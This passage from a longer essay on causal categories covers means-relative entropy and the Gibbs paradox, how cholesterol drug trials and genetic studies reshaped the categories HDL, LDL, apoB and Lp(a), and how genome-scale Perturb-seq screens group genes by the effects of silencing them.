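Many physicists dislike the idea that entropy depends on the experimenter, because it seems to make a measurable quantity a matter of opinion. Jaynes replies that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on what they know about fish.

The reply is only partly convincing, because an experimenter can have knowledge without control, or control without knowledge. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) equates the entropy of mixing with lost information. For equal amounts of two gases, this is one bit per molecule, which records the side the molecule started on. But someone who had all that information would get no work from it without a selective piston or something else that acts on the two gases differently. Myrvold gives the example of two gases that differ in colour when no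 available operation can exploit the difference. An experimenter can watch them mix but loses no opportunity to get work, so the entropy of mixing is zero. Conversely, two gases might look the same to every instrument and still respond differently to a piston. The entropy of mixing therefore depends on the experimenter's control rather than their knowledge. Jaynes's story fits this, since he attributes the later scientists' greater knowledge to their greater control.

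In *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics* (2011), Myrvold calls quantities of this kind *means-relative*, because they depend on an agent's means of gathering information about a system and manipulating it. He traces the view to James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in the 1870s that two gases "hitherto supposed to be the same" might turn out to be different and separable. Maxwell also thought that the idea of dissipated energy, energy that has become too disorderly to use, would occur only to beings such as humans, who can harness some energy but cannot seize every molecule at the right moment.

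Myrvold's 2020 paper makes this precise. Let M be a set of possible manipulations. The entropy difference between states a and b is

S_M(a → b) = the least upper bound of Σ Qᵢ/Tᵢ over all manipulations in M that lead from a to b,

where Qᵢ is the heat that the system absorbs from a heat bath at temperature Tᵢ. The least upper bound is the smallest number that none of these sums exceeds. If M contains both selective pistons, the difference between unmixed and mixed argon is 5.76 joules per kelvin. If M contains nothing that acts differently on A1 and A2, the two count as the same state and the difference is zero. People choose M, but once they have chosen it, physics determines the number and anyone can measure it. M can also include manipulations that no human can perform, so the definition does not depend on human abilities in particular.

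Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, reach a similar conclusion and call thermodynamics "resource-relative". They reject Maxwell's further claim that the second law holds only because people are too clumsy to handle single molecules. People can now handle single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed. Myrvold agrees about engines. A new ability can reduce entropy as calculated by someone without that ability, but no ability consistent with the ordinary laws of mechanics will let an engine reliably exceed the known efficiency limit over a full cycle. Abilities therefore affect which states count as different, but they do not let anyone evade the second law.

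The relevant "agent" does not need a mind either. Rovelli (2013) argues in *Relative information at the foundation of physics* that the relevant variables are those through which another physical system interacts with the gas. A Whifnium piston interacts differently with A1 and A2, and a steel piston does not, regardless of what anyone believes about argon. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026) state this point in their title, *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*.

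Myrvold holds that thermodynamics, understood as a theory about manipulations, cannot be fundamental. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) replies that he gets this result by leaving something fundamental out of the theory's axioms, and asks why a theory about manipulations could not be fundamental. Both sides can still agree on how much work each experimenter gets from the argon.

### Solutions that leave out the experimenter

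Other solutions to the Gibbs paradox do not involve anyone's abilities. Many textbooks appeal to quantum mechanics, in which swapping two identical particles does not produce a new state. Counting states this way gives no entropy of mixing for identical particles and the full amount for different ones, whether or not anyone can separate them. Myrvold, following the physicist Robert Swendsen, explains that paint is a problem for this solution. Paint contains tiny blobs of material, perhaps no two with exactly the same number of atoms. If any difference between particles were enough to produce an entropy of mixing, removing a partition from a can of paint would raise the paint's entropy, and putting the partition back would lower it again. That conclusion is wrong unless someone can manipulate the blobs one by one.

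Versteegh and Dieks (2011), in *The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles*, also reject the quantum solution. They argue that identical classical particles are always distinguishable, because each follows its own path. Statistical-mechanical entropy, which counts accessible micro-states, therefore rises even when a gas mixes with itself, while thermodynamic entropy does not. They see no contradiction, because the two entropies are different concepts. Confirming the rise would require tracking individual particles, so it does not affect ordinary large-scale measurements.

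Wills challenges the appeal to pistons more directly. If two gases count as different only when some membrane could separate them, the definition relies on something outside thermodynamics. It is also unclear how to apply it to magnets, elastic bands or black holes. Wills proposes a criterion that uses only the mathematics of thermodynamics. This would make the theory tidier, but the theory's equations still need a list of variables. Someone has to decide whether the list includes one amount of argon or two, and that decision still seems to depend on what the experimenter can do.

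The jump also has more than one explanation. Myrvold compares it to immortal ants crawling towards a hill one metre high. Any ant that moves, however slowly, eventually reaches the top, while an ant that stands still never leaves the ground. Similarly, very similar gases take longer to separate, but entropy does not depend on how long this takes if M includes arbitrarily slow manipulations. In quantum mechanics, two gases can also be partly distinguishable. According to *Colloquium* (2026), Armen Allahverdyan and Theo Nieuwenhuizen showed in 2006 that the work available from mixing such gases falls smoothly to zero as their quantum states become the same.

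Quantum mechanics also limits Jaynes's argument. In *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020) model two gases that differ only in a hidden property, which they call spin. Their experimenter can act on the particles' positions but cannot act on their spins or detect them directly. In the classical version, this experimenter gains nothing from the difference between the gases, as Jaynes would expect. In the quantum version, the rules for swapping identical particles link their possible spatial arrangements to their spins, so acting on positions has different results for different spins. When there are many particles and far more possible positions, the experimenter can extract as much work as someone with full access to the spins. A distinction can therefore be useful to an agent that can neither control nor directly detect the underlying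 property, as long as that property affects the results of the agent's actions.

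## Cholesterol: what new drugs did to a medical category

Whifnium is imaginary, but doctors have had a similar experience with cholesterol, a fatty substance that every cell needs but that can build up as plaque in artery walls. Blood carries it inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) can lodge in artery walls, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) takes some cholesterol back to the liver. For decades doctors mostly measured *total cholesterol*, the amount in all the particles combined. Later they considered LDL and HDL separately, then lost confidence in HDL as a target, and many now prefer to count particles rather than measure the cholesterol inside them. They wanted to prevent heart attacks and strokes throughout, so a change of goals does not explain why their categories changed.

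### Same total, different effects

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses total cholesterol as its main example of an ambiguous manipulation. In the paper's hypothetical version, LDL causes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and each can be low or high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
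| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

One way of setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 0.1, and the other gives a risk of 0.8. In the example population, a fifth of people have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall risk about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on the method. Someone who only observes people with medium total cholesterol will see a risk of about 0.61, which neither manipulation would produce.

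A randomised trial would not expose the problem. If researchers test one drug that reaches the medium level by raising HDL, they will measure a risk of 0.1, and their data will not show that another drug could give 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines regard a single number as misleading here. The full range of possible effects, or "can't tell", would be a better answer.

Real diets change both quantities by degrees. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each milligram per decilitre (mg/dl) of LDL cholesterol adds 0.1 percentage points to someone's ten-year risk of a heart attack, and each mg/dl of HDL cholesterol takes away 0.2. Two diets each lower the total by 20:

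| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −22 | +2 | −20 | −2.6 points |
| B | −8 | −12 | −20 | +1.6 points |

Now suppose that neither diet exists, and that every available treatment takes 80 per cent of the fall from LDL and 20 per cent from HDL. Lowering the total by 20 then always means lowering LDL by 16 and HDL by 4, which reduces the risk by 0.8 points. In general, if LDL accounts for a share k of every change in the total, a change of ΔT alters the risk by

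[0.1k − 0.2(1 − k)] × ΔT.

As long as k is fixed, the term in brackets is constant, so doctors can treat total cholesterol as a cause, like years of schooling under a fixed timetable. Two patients with the same total may still have different risks, but a given fall in the total helps both equally. Diet B would change k, so doctors could no longer treat the total as a cause.

Total cholesterol could also be a reliable category for predicting heart disease if the risk depended only on the total. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high, and nothing else affects it. No new diet would then give anyone a reason to split the category to predict heart disease. But the example also includes another disease that depends only on HDL, and setting the total to medium still has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

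The early treatments were close to the fixed-ratio case. In the Lipid Research Clinics trial, published in 1984, American researchers gave 3,806 men with high cholesterol either a placebo or cholestyramine, a resin that binds bile acids in the gut. Over about seven years, the men taking the resin had 19 per cent fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths than those taking the placebo. Almost all of the fall in their total cholesterol came from LDL, so lowering total cholesterol with the resin amounted to lowering LDL.

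### Drugs that raised HDL

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and several companies developed drugs to raise it by blocking cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol from HDL into LDL and similar particles. The drugs raise HDL cholesterol, often by far more than any diet can, and most lower LDL cholesterol too. Four reached large trials, in which most patients were already taking statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL.

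| Drug (trial, year of results) | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE, 2007) | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES, 2012) | 15,871 | about +30% | little change | no difference |
| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE, 2017) | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | no difference |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL, 2017) | 30,449 | +104% | −17% or −41%, depending on the test | 9% fewer |

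*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) describes the first of these trials. It was stopped early, when 93 patients on torcetrapib had died compared with 59 in the other group. Since the drug also lowered LDL, it should have prevented some heart attacks even if HDL did nothing. But it raised blood pressure by about 5 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These are *off-target effects*, meaning they do not come from blocking CETP. Torcetrapib was therefore not an intervention on HDL in Woodward's sense, because it could affect the heart by other routes.

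Anyone who still believed that raising HDL helped could blame the side effects. That defence was reasonable, but it resembles Sofia's reply to Omar. If every failed drug counts as a botched intervention on HDL, no trial can refute the belief. A trial of dalcetrapib made the defence much harder to sustain, because the drug had little effect on LDL or blood pressure and so came closer than the others to changing HDL alone. Gregory Schwartz and colleagues gave dalcetrapib or a placebo to patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. After a median of 31 months, the rate of major events was 8.3 per cent with dalcetrapib and 8.0 per cent with placebo.

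Anacetrapib did help. Over about four years, 10.8 per cent of patients taking it had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8 per cent of those on placebo. The fall in LDL and similar particles is enough to explain this benefit without the doubling of HDL. In an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, Ray, a specialist in preventing heart disease, gives the rule of thumb that lowering LDL cholesterol by 38 mg/dl reduces the risk of cardiovascular events by 22 per cent. In the anacetrapib trial, cholesterol outside HDL fell by 17 mg/dl, for which the rule predicts a reduction in risk of about 10 per cent.

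HDL cholesterol, the protective part in the 2004 example, thus also failed as a target. Cardiologists have since found another use for the drugs that raise it. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports on a conference talk that presented these drugs, called CETP inhibitors, as an option for high-risk patients who cannot reach their LDL goals.

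### Genetic variants as natural interventions

Genetics also provides evidence about what would happen if HDL rose. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one more or less at random, so if a gene variant raises HDL, chance gives some people higher HDL for life. Comparing carriers of the variant with non-carriers is called *Mendelian randomisation*. The comparison is informative about HDL only if the variant has no effect on heart disease except through HDL, and if carriers and non-carriers do not differ in ancestry or other relevant ways. Torcetrapib failed the first condition.

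Benjamin Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a variant of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6 per cent of people carry the variant. Their HDL cholesterol is about 5 mg/dl higher than other people's, while their other blood fats are much the same. Given the ordinary correlation between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had 13 per cent fewer of them. But in a comparison of some 21,000 people who had had a heart attack with 95,000 who had not, carriers had the same risk as everyone else. A score built from 14 other HDL variants was not clearly linked to lower risk either, but a similar score for LDL strongly predicted heart attacks.

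HDL cholesterol therefore seems to resemble the vertical bar in the image experiment, which predicted the viewer's behaviour without causing it. Low HDL often accompanies obesity, diabetes and high triglycerides (another blood fat), and these may account for much of the correlation.

Some property of HDL other than its cholesterol content might still prove useful to change. In 2016 Paolo Zanoni and colleagues reported on a rare variant that disables the receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol from HDL. Carriers have high HDL cholesterol but a higher risk of coronary disease, probably because the cholesterol stays in the blood. Raising HDL cholesterol is thus itself an ambiguous manipulation, since someone can do it by making more particles, overfilling the existing ones or blocking their removal from the blood.

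### Counting particles instead of cholesterol

Each LDL particle contains exactly one molecule of a protein called apolipoprotein B, or apoB. So does each of the other particles that can carry cholesterol into artery walls, but HDL particles contain none. A blood test for apoB therefore counts the harmful particles, while a test for LDL cholesterol measures the amount of cholesterol in one type of these particles.

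To see how the two measures group patients, take three people and consider only their LDL particles, in arbitrary units:

| Person | Particles | Cholesterol in each | LDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Carl | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Grouping by LDL cholesterol puts Ana with Ben, but grouping by particle count puts her with Carl, so the two sets of categories cut across each other. The earlier step from total cholesterol to separate values for LDL, HDL and the remaining cholesterol split the old categories without cutting across them, because the three values add up to the total. But using LDL alone does cut across the old categories, since people with the same LDL can have different totals, and vice versa.

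Recording both apoB and LDL cholesterol only divides patients into finer groups, but replacing one measure with the other regroups them. The splitting result assumes unlimited memory, whereas doctors following treatment guidelines tend to have only one or two target numbers.

For a long time the choice between LDL cholesterol and apoB made little practical difference. Statins remove LDL particles from the blood, so they lower both measures together, though not by exactly the same percentage. CETP inhibitors also reduce the amount of cholesterol in each particle, so they can lower LDL cholesterol more than apoB. In the anacetrapib trial, LDL cholesterol fell by 41 per cent when measured by a standard laboratory test but by 17 per cent when measured by a more laborious method, while apoB fell by 18 per cent. With evacetrapib, LDL cholesterol fell by 31 per cent and apoB by only about half as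 much, and after about two years patients had no fewer cardiovascular events than those on placebo. The trial's short duration may be part of the reason, since anacetrapib's benefit took time to appear.

Genetic studies support the particle count more directly. Brian Ference and colleagues (2017) examined people with variants that mimic the combined effect of a statin and a CETP inhibitor. These people had lower LDL cholesterol than their apoB would suggest, but their risk was in line with their apoB. In a 2019 study of about 650,000 people, Ference and colleagues compared variants that mainly lower triglycerides with variants that mainly lower LDL cholesterol. Both kinds were associated with about 23 per cent lower coronary risk for each 10 mg/dl reduction in apoB. If it makes no difference how apoB is lowered, then lowering it is not ambiguous, as in Spirtes and Scheines's second example.

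LDL cholesterol remains a good target for most existing drugs. Ray tells Campbell that lowering it through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. Regulators were confident enough in this target to approve enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL cholesterol by more than half, in July 2026, before anyone had tested whether the pill prevents heart attacks.

### Lipoprotein(a)

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a). Its level depends mostly on a person's genes and stays fairly constant for life. It looked like a promising drug target because it is a strong genetic risk factor for heart disease that statins do not lower (Mishra, 2026, *Trial Tuesday*).

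Researchers also used genetic studies to predict how much a drug might help. Stephen Burgess and colleagues (2018) estimated that people whose genes give them 10 mg/dl less Lp(a) have about 5.8 per cent less coronary disease, compared with 14.5 per cent less for the same difference in LDL cholesterol. They therefore suggested that a drug would have to lower Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dl to match the benefit of lowering LDL cholesterol by 39 mg/dl.

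Pelacarsen, which stops the liver from making apolipoprotein(a), was the first drug used to test the idea in a large trial. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial enrolled more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease and Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dl, across 42 countries. Each received a monthly injection of either 80 milligrams of pelacarsen or a placebo, alongside their usual treatment. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), published with the full results on 7 November, pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78 per cent but made no difference to the time before a major cardiovascular event.

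According to the Austrian medical site Gesund.at, in *Pelacarsen senkt Lp(a), verhindert aber keine Herz-Kreislauf-Ereignisse* (2026), the median level of Lp(a) after a year was 64.4 nanomoles per litre (nmol/l) with pelacarsen and 233.4 with placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3 per cent of the pelacarsen group and 12.1 per cent of the placebo group had a heart attack, a stroke or an urgent procedure to open a coronary artery, or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 1.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.15. Patients who started with especially high Lp(a) did no better.

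The result falls clearly short of the genetic forecast. The difference of 169 nmol/l between the groups corresponds to very roughly 70 to 85 mg/dl. Combined with Ray's rule for LDL, Burgess and colleagues' estimate implies about 15 to 19 per cent fewer events, but the trial's confidence interval allows for a reduction of at most 10 per cent. About 21 per cent of the pelacarsen group stopped treatment early, but even if that had removed a fifth of the expected benefit, a reduction of 12 to 15 per cent would have remained.

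### Why the genetic forecast failed

Lp(a) may be a sign of risk rather than a cause, a general point that Vohnoutka (2026) raises about the trial in *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks*. This is less plausible for Lp(a) than for HDL. The variants that best predict Lp(a) lie in or near the gene for apolipoprotein(a), so it is hard to see how they could cause heart disease by an unrelated route. They affect the size of the protein as well as the number of particles, and pelacarsen changes only the number. However, in a large Icelandic study in 2019, Daniel Gudbjartsson and colleagues found that the number of particles explains the risk and that the protein's size does not add to it.

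Timing seems a better explanation. The Madrid cardiologist Almudena Castro argues in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it with a drug at 60, when plaque has already formed. Lowering Lp(a) would then be another ambiguous manipulation, with a lifelong version and a late version that differ in timing rather than in which components they change. The genetic forecast assumed that a late reduction in Lp(a) keeps as much of the lifelong benefit as a late reduction in LDL does. Late reductions in LDL clearly work, so the explanation also needs a reason why the two particles would differ.

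Ray offers one. He tells Campbell that he still considers Lp(a) a cause, but that it "can't behave like LDL cholesterol". For example, it might make plaque less stable rather than add to it. Lowering Lp(a) might then help more than it did in this trial if the patients had not yet had a heart attack, or if their other risks were poorly controlled.

Those patients were unusually well treated. Gesund.at reports that their LDL cholesterol averaged only 65 mg/dl, 95 per cent took statins, and more than half also took ezetimibe, another drug that lowers LDL. There may therefore have been little risk left for pelacarsen to reduce. But 12 per cent of the placebo group still had a major event, so the patients were still at risk.

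The trial does not exclude a smaller role for Lp(a). Each Lp(a) particle contains one molecule of apoB, so removing 169 nmol/l of Lp(a) removes at most about 9 mg/dl of apoB. If Lp(a) particles were no worse than LDL particles, the benefit would be about 8 per cent, by a rough calculation from the statin trials. That is just inside this trial's confidence interval. The trial does count against the view that, for patients like these, Lp(a) particles are several times as harmful as LDL particles. Trials of olpasiran and lepodisiran, which both lower Lp(a) by more than 90 per cent, are still running and may help to distinguish between these explanations.

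### A drug that changes everything at once

Results for obicetrapib, the newest CETP inhibitor, will be harder to interpret because the drug changes several blood markers at once. In the BROADWAY trial, according to slides from its maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2025), it lowered LDL cholesterol by 32.6 per cent and Lp(a) by 33.5 per cent compared with placebo. In a pooled analysis of several trials, NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), apoB fell by 21.7 per cent with the drug and 3.6 per cent with placebo. Obicetrapib also raises HDL. If patients have fewer heart attacks, that result alone will not show which change was responsible, although the earlier trials make apoB the best candidate.

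Some early results suggest a benefit. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* reports 21 per cent fewer major cardiovascular events after one year in BROADWAY, but the company designed that trial to measure LDL cholesterol. The proper test is PREVAIL, which compares obicetrapib with placebo in about 9,000 patients with cardiovascular disease whose LDL cholesterol remains at 55 mg/dl or more despite treatment.

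PREVAIL has no result yet. The company planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expected to report it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. The trial should finish by the end of 2027 unless the interim result ends it early. The European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol in September 2026, on condition that the company later supplies the final PREVAIL results, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *European Commission approves obicetrapib* (2026).

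### Drugs, measurement and genes

Most of the new categories came from better measurement, not from new treatments. John Gofman and colleagues separated lipoproteins by density in an ultracentrifuge around 1950, when no drug could raise HDL by 70 per cent. Kåre Berg discovered Lp(a) with antibodies in 1963, about half a century before drugs that target it reached patients. In 1980 Allan Sniderman and colleagues described people with coronary disease who had normal LDL cholesterol but too many LDL particles. In all three cases, researchers could measure a difference long before they could change it separately.

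New drugs had more influence on which of these differences doctors treated as causes. Observational studies had made HDL cholesterol look protective for decades, until trials of torcetrapib and dalcetrapib led many cardiologists to doubt that it was. The CETP inhibitors also showed that a drug can change LDL cholesterol and the number of particles by different amounts, which gave doctors a practical reason to care about a distinction Sniderman had drawn much earlier. This fits the idea that new interventions change causal categories, although here the drugs led doctors to select among distinctions that measurement had already supplied.

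Even that did not strictly require a new drug. Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL and lowers LDL in large doses, has been available since the 1950s, so doctors could already move the two in opposite directions. But they learned only from large trials in the 2010s that raising HDL with niacin adds nothing to statin treatment. An available intervention does little to help distinguish causes from signs until someone tests it carefully.

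Evidence from genetic variants further weakens the link between an agent's causal categories and the interventions available to it. Researchers can't change a person's genes at conception and follow the effects for sixty years, but they learned from naturally occurring variants that HDL cholesterol probably does not prevent heart attacks. An agent can therefore revise its causal categories by studying natural equivalents of interventions it could never perform. Castro suggests in SMC España that genetics is better at ruling out drug targets than at finding them. HDL and Lp(a) fit that pattern, although LDL is a large exception.

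A category can also remain useful after it fails as a drug target. The Lp(a)HORIZON researchers still urge everyone to have their Lp(a) measured, the American Heart Association notes, because people with high levels can then reduce their other risks. Measuring Lp(a) still helps doctors decide whom to treat with the drugs that do work, even if lowering it achieves nothing. Only a drug could have revealed this difference between Lp(a)'s value as a measurement and its value as a target, because no known genetic variant leaves Lp(a) high for sixty years and then cuts it by 78 per cent.

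## Genes grouped by what happens when each is switched off

The large trials of HDL-raising drugs tested four interventions over more than a decade. Molecular biologists can now carry out thousands of interventions in a single experiment by switching off a different gene in each cell and recording how the other genes respond. They then group genes whose loss has similar effects. These groups are based entirely on the effects of interventions, and biologists can compare them with the categories they already had.

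### Silencing one gene per cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and the best-known genes contain instructions for making proteins. To use such a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and builds the protein from the copy. The gene's *expression* is the amount of RNA the cell makes from it.

Biologists can lower the expression of a chosen gene with *CRISPR interference*. The technique uses an altered form of Cas9, a bacterial protein that normally cuts DNA. The altered protein can't cut, and it carries an attachment that shuts genes down. A short RNA guide matches the beginning of one gene and holds the protein there, so the cell makes far fewer RNA copies of that gene. To silence another gene, biologists only need a different guide.

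*Perturb-seq*, which dates from 2016, does this for many genes at once. Researchers load a library of guides into viruses and infect a flask of cells with so few viruses that most infected cells receive a guide for only one gene. About a week later, they separate the cells into droplets and sequence each cell's RNA. The guide identifies the gene they silenced in that cell, and the rest of the RNA shows how the cell responded. Cells whose guides match no gene serve as controls.

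Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, were the first to cover nearly every gene that a human cell line expresses. They silenced 9,866 genes in K562 cells, which come from a leukaemia. In further screens they silenced roughly 2,000 genes that most cells need, in both K562 cells and RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. The screens yielded usable data on more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 for each gene. The typical guide lowered its target's expression by 85.5 per cent in K562 cells and 91.6 per cent in RPE1 cells. People chose the genes and designed the guides, and used viruses and sequencing machines for the repetitive work.

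The procedure is close to the method for constructing a fundamental causal partition, which groups states by the effects of setting them. Here each state is the silencing of one gene, and the effect is the expression of every gene in the cell. Applied strictly, the method would put almost every gene in its own category, because silencing a gene lowers that gene's own RNA. Replogle and colleagues therefore used a looser standard. They averaged the expression of all the cells in which they had silenced a given gene, and counted two genes as similar if their averages were strongly correlated, meaning that silencing either one raised and lowered the expression of largely the same genes.

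Correlation ignores the size of an effect. If silencing B changes everything three times as much as silencing A, the correlation is 1, although an exact partition would separate the two genes. The looser standard makes sense here because guides differ in strength, so a small effect may only reflect a weak guide. About 7.5 per cent of the interventions also silenced a neighbouring gene, so, like torcetrapib, they could have effects by a second route.

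The grouping leaves out most genes. Only 31 per cent of the knockdowns (partial silencings of a gene) detectably changed overall expression in K562 cells, compared with 2 per cent of the controls. For now, the rest form one large category of genes whose partial silencing makes no detectable difference to this type of cell.

### How the groups compare with those biologists had named

Many proteins work in *complexes*, groups of proteins that bind together and function as a unit. Replogle and colleagues found that the 1,973 genes with the strongest effects included most of the members of 327 already catalogued complexes. Pairs of genes from the same complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. An algorithm that did not use the catalogue sorted the 1,973 genes into 64 clusters, which largely matched familiar processes such as DNA replication, cell division and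 the breakdown of proteins.

The clusters also suggested functions for little-studied genes. Ten of these genes resembled known genes for building one half or the other of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins. Replogle and colleagues silenced each of the ten separately, and in nine cases this caused clear defects in ribosome production, always in the half expected from the gene's cluster. These genes fitted into a category that humans already had.

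The main surprise was Integrator, a complex with 14 core members that helps cells produce certain small RNAs and finish copying genes. Its members did not all cluster together:

| Integrator members | Most similar to | Effect of silencing on RNA splicing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 | Each other, and weakly 6 and 12 | Severe errors |
| 3, 4, 9 and 11 | Each other and splicing regulators | Severe errors |
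| 10, 13 and 14 | Each other and C7orf26, a gene of unknown function | No substantial errors |

Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of an RNA copy. It depends on small RNAs that Integrator helps to make, which explains why part of Integrator resembles the splicing machinery. These groups split Integrator, and the second also spans older categories, because it combines part of Integrator with outside genes.

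Biologists kept the older category. Replogle and colleagues showed that the protein from C7orf26 binds to members 10, 13 and 14, and proposed renaming the gene *INTS15*, which makes it a fifteenth member. Images of Integrator's structure had already shown a backbone and a cutting part that match the first two groups, and biochemists had already isolated 10, 13 and 14 as a unit. As with lipoproteins, measurement found most of the distinctions first, and the interventions then showed that they matter for how the cell works.

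Changing the effect of interest changed the groups even when the interventions stayed the same. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, have a small genome with 13 protein-coding genes. When Replogle and colleagues silenced genes that mitochondria depend on, the genes in the cell's nucleus responded in much the same way regardless of which gene was silenced. The 13 mitochondrial genes responded differently to the loss of different complexes. A classifier that used them identified the affected complex 64 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one that used the nuclear genes. Someone who looked only at the nuclear genes would have one broad category, "mitochondrial trouble", where the mitochondrial genes support several.

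Another readout grouped genes that average expression had connected only loosely. Silencing TTK, a gene that helps cells divide their chromosomes evenly, left 76 per cent of RPE1 cells with abnormal chromosomes, compared with 2 per cent of untreated cells. Different cells gained or lost different chromosomes, so their average expression describes each of them poorly. Replogle and colleagues then scored every knockdown by how much it disturbed the chromosomes. The high scorers ranged from genes for the cell's internal skeleton to genes for DNA repair. Any cancer biologist would recognise "genes that keep chromosomes stable" as a category, but it cuts across the groups based on average expression.

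How genes group also depends on the type of cell. In K562 cells, the pattern of similarities between genes was much the same six and eight days after infection, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between K562 and RPE1 cells was only 0.37. Some of that gap may be noise, but a grouping from one type of cell is clearly an unreliable guide to the grouping in another.

### Were the older categories independent of intervention?

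The match with existing categories is less impressive because biologists often did not form those categories by observation alone. In 1980, for example, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus sorted mutations in fruit flies by the damage they did to the larva. They called one class "gap" mutants, because the larvae lack a run of neighbouring segments, and another "pair-rule" mutants, because the defect recurs in every second segment. Biologists still use the terms "gap gene" and "pair-rule gene", which classify genes by what goes wrong without them.

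Biochemists usually identify protein complexes in a different way, by breaking cells open, pulling out one protein and finding what is attached to it. Grouping by attachment gives much the same units as grouping by silencing, even though the two methods act on cells in quite different ways. This agreement is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It would be stronger evidence if the methods had come from different kinds of agent, instead of from one scientific community studying the same complexes.

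Much of the new detail seems to come from recording more effects of interventions that biologists could already make, rather than from new abilities to intervene. Biologists could silence single genes long before Perturb-seq, but their large screens tended to record one simple result, such as how fast the cells grew. Replogle and colleagues note that this can lump together genes that act by different mechanisms. In their data, 771 knockdowns changed gene expression but hardly affected growth, so a growth screen would have grouped those genes with genes whose knockdown has no effect.

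Silencing two genes at once is more clearly a new ability, and it can distinguish genes that look alike when silenced one at a time. Silencing either PTPN1 or KDM1A pushes K562 cells to mature into a type of white blood cell. Silencing both pushes them considerably further, which suggests that the two genes act by different mechanisms. But the 9,866 genes form almost 49 million pairs, so testing every pair in 100 cells would take nearly 5 billion cells.

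There might be fewer extra categories than that number suggests. If the effects of two knockdowns add up, two genes with the same effect singly will also have the same effect in combination with any third gene, so testing pairs gives no reason to separate them. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports that adding single-gene effects predicts the results well in a standard dataset of paired changes, which suggests that many interactions are weak. The genes in that dataset were turned up rather than down, so the result may not carry over to silencing.

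### Predicting interventions that nobody has made

Even single knockdowns are too numerous to repeat in every type of cell, though the datasets are growing quickly. ACIR's *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells* summarises a 2026 study of immune cells from four donors, in which some knockdowns had different effects in resting and stimulated cells. *VCWorld* (2025) describes Tahoe-100M as a counterpart to Perturb-seq that measures the effects of drugs instead of genetic changes. The sequencing company Illumina has begun an atlas of a billion cells, covering more than 200 disease-related cell lines. In all these projects, people choose the interventions and laboratories carry them out.

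Researchers hope that models trained on such data can replace some of the experiments. These models are hard to evaluate because a cell with one silenced gene still resembles an ordinary cell in most respects, so a model can score well by predicting that nothing happens. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that all the models it tested on the data from Replogle and colleagues predicted total expression well but did much worse at predicting how expression changes.

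A fairer test compares a model with a simple baseline, such as the average response to all interventions. That baseline predicts the same result whichever gene is silenced, so it in effect puts every gene in a single category. A model that cannot beat it has not shown that it can usefully distinguish between interventions.

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public contest based on 300 knockdowns in embryonic stem cells. Contestants received the results for some of the knockdowns and had to predict the rest. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. When scored by average error per gene, almost all of them did worse than the baseline.

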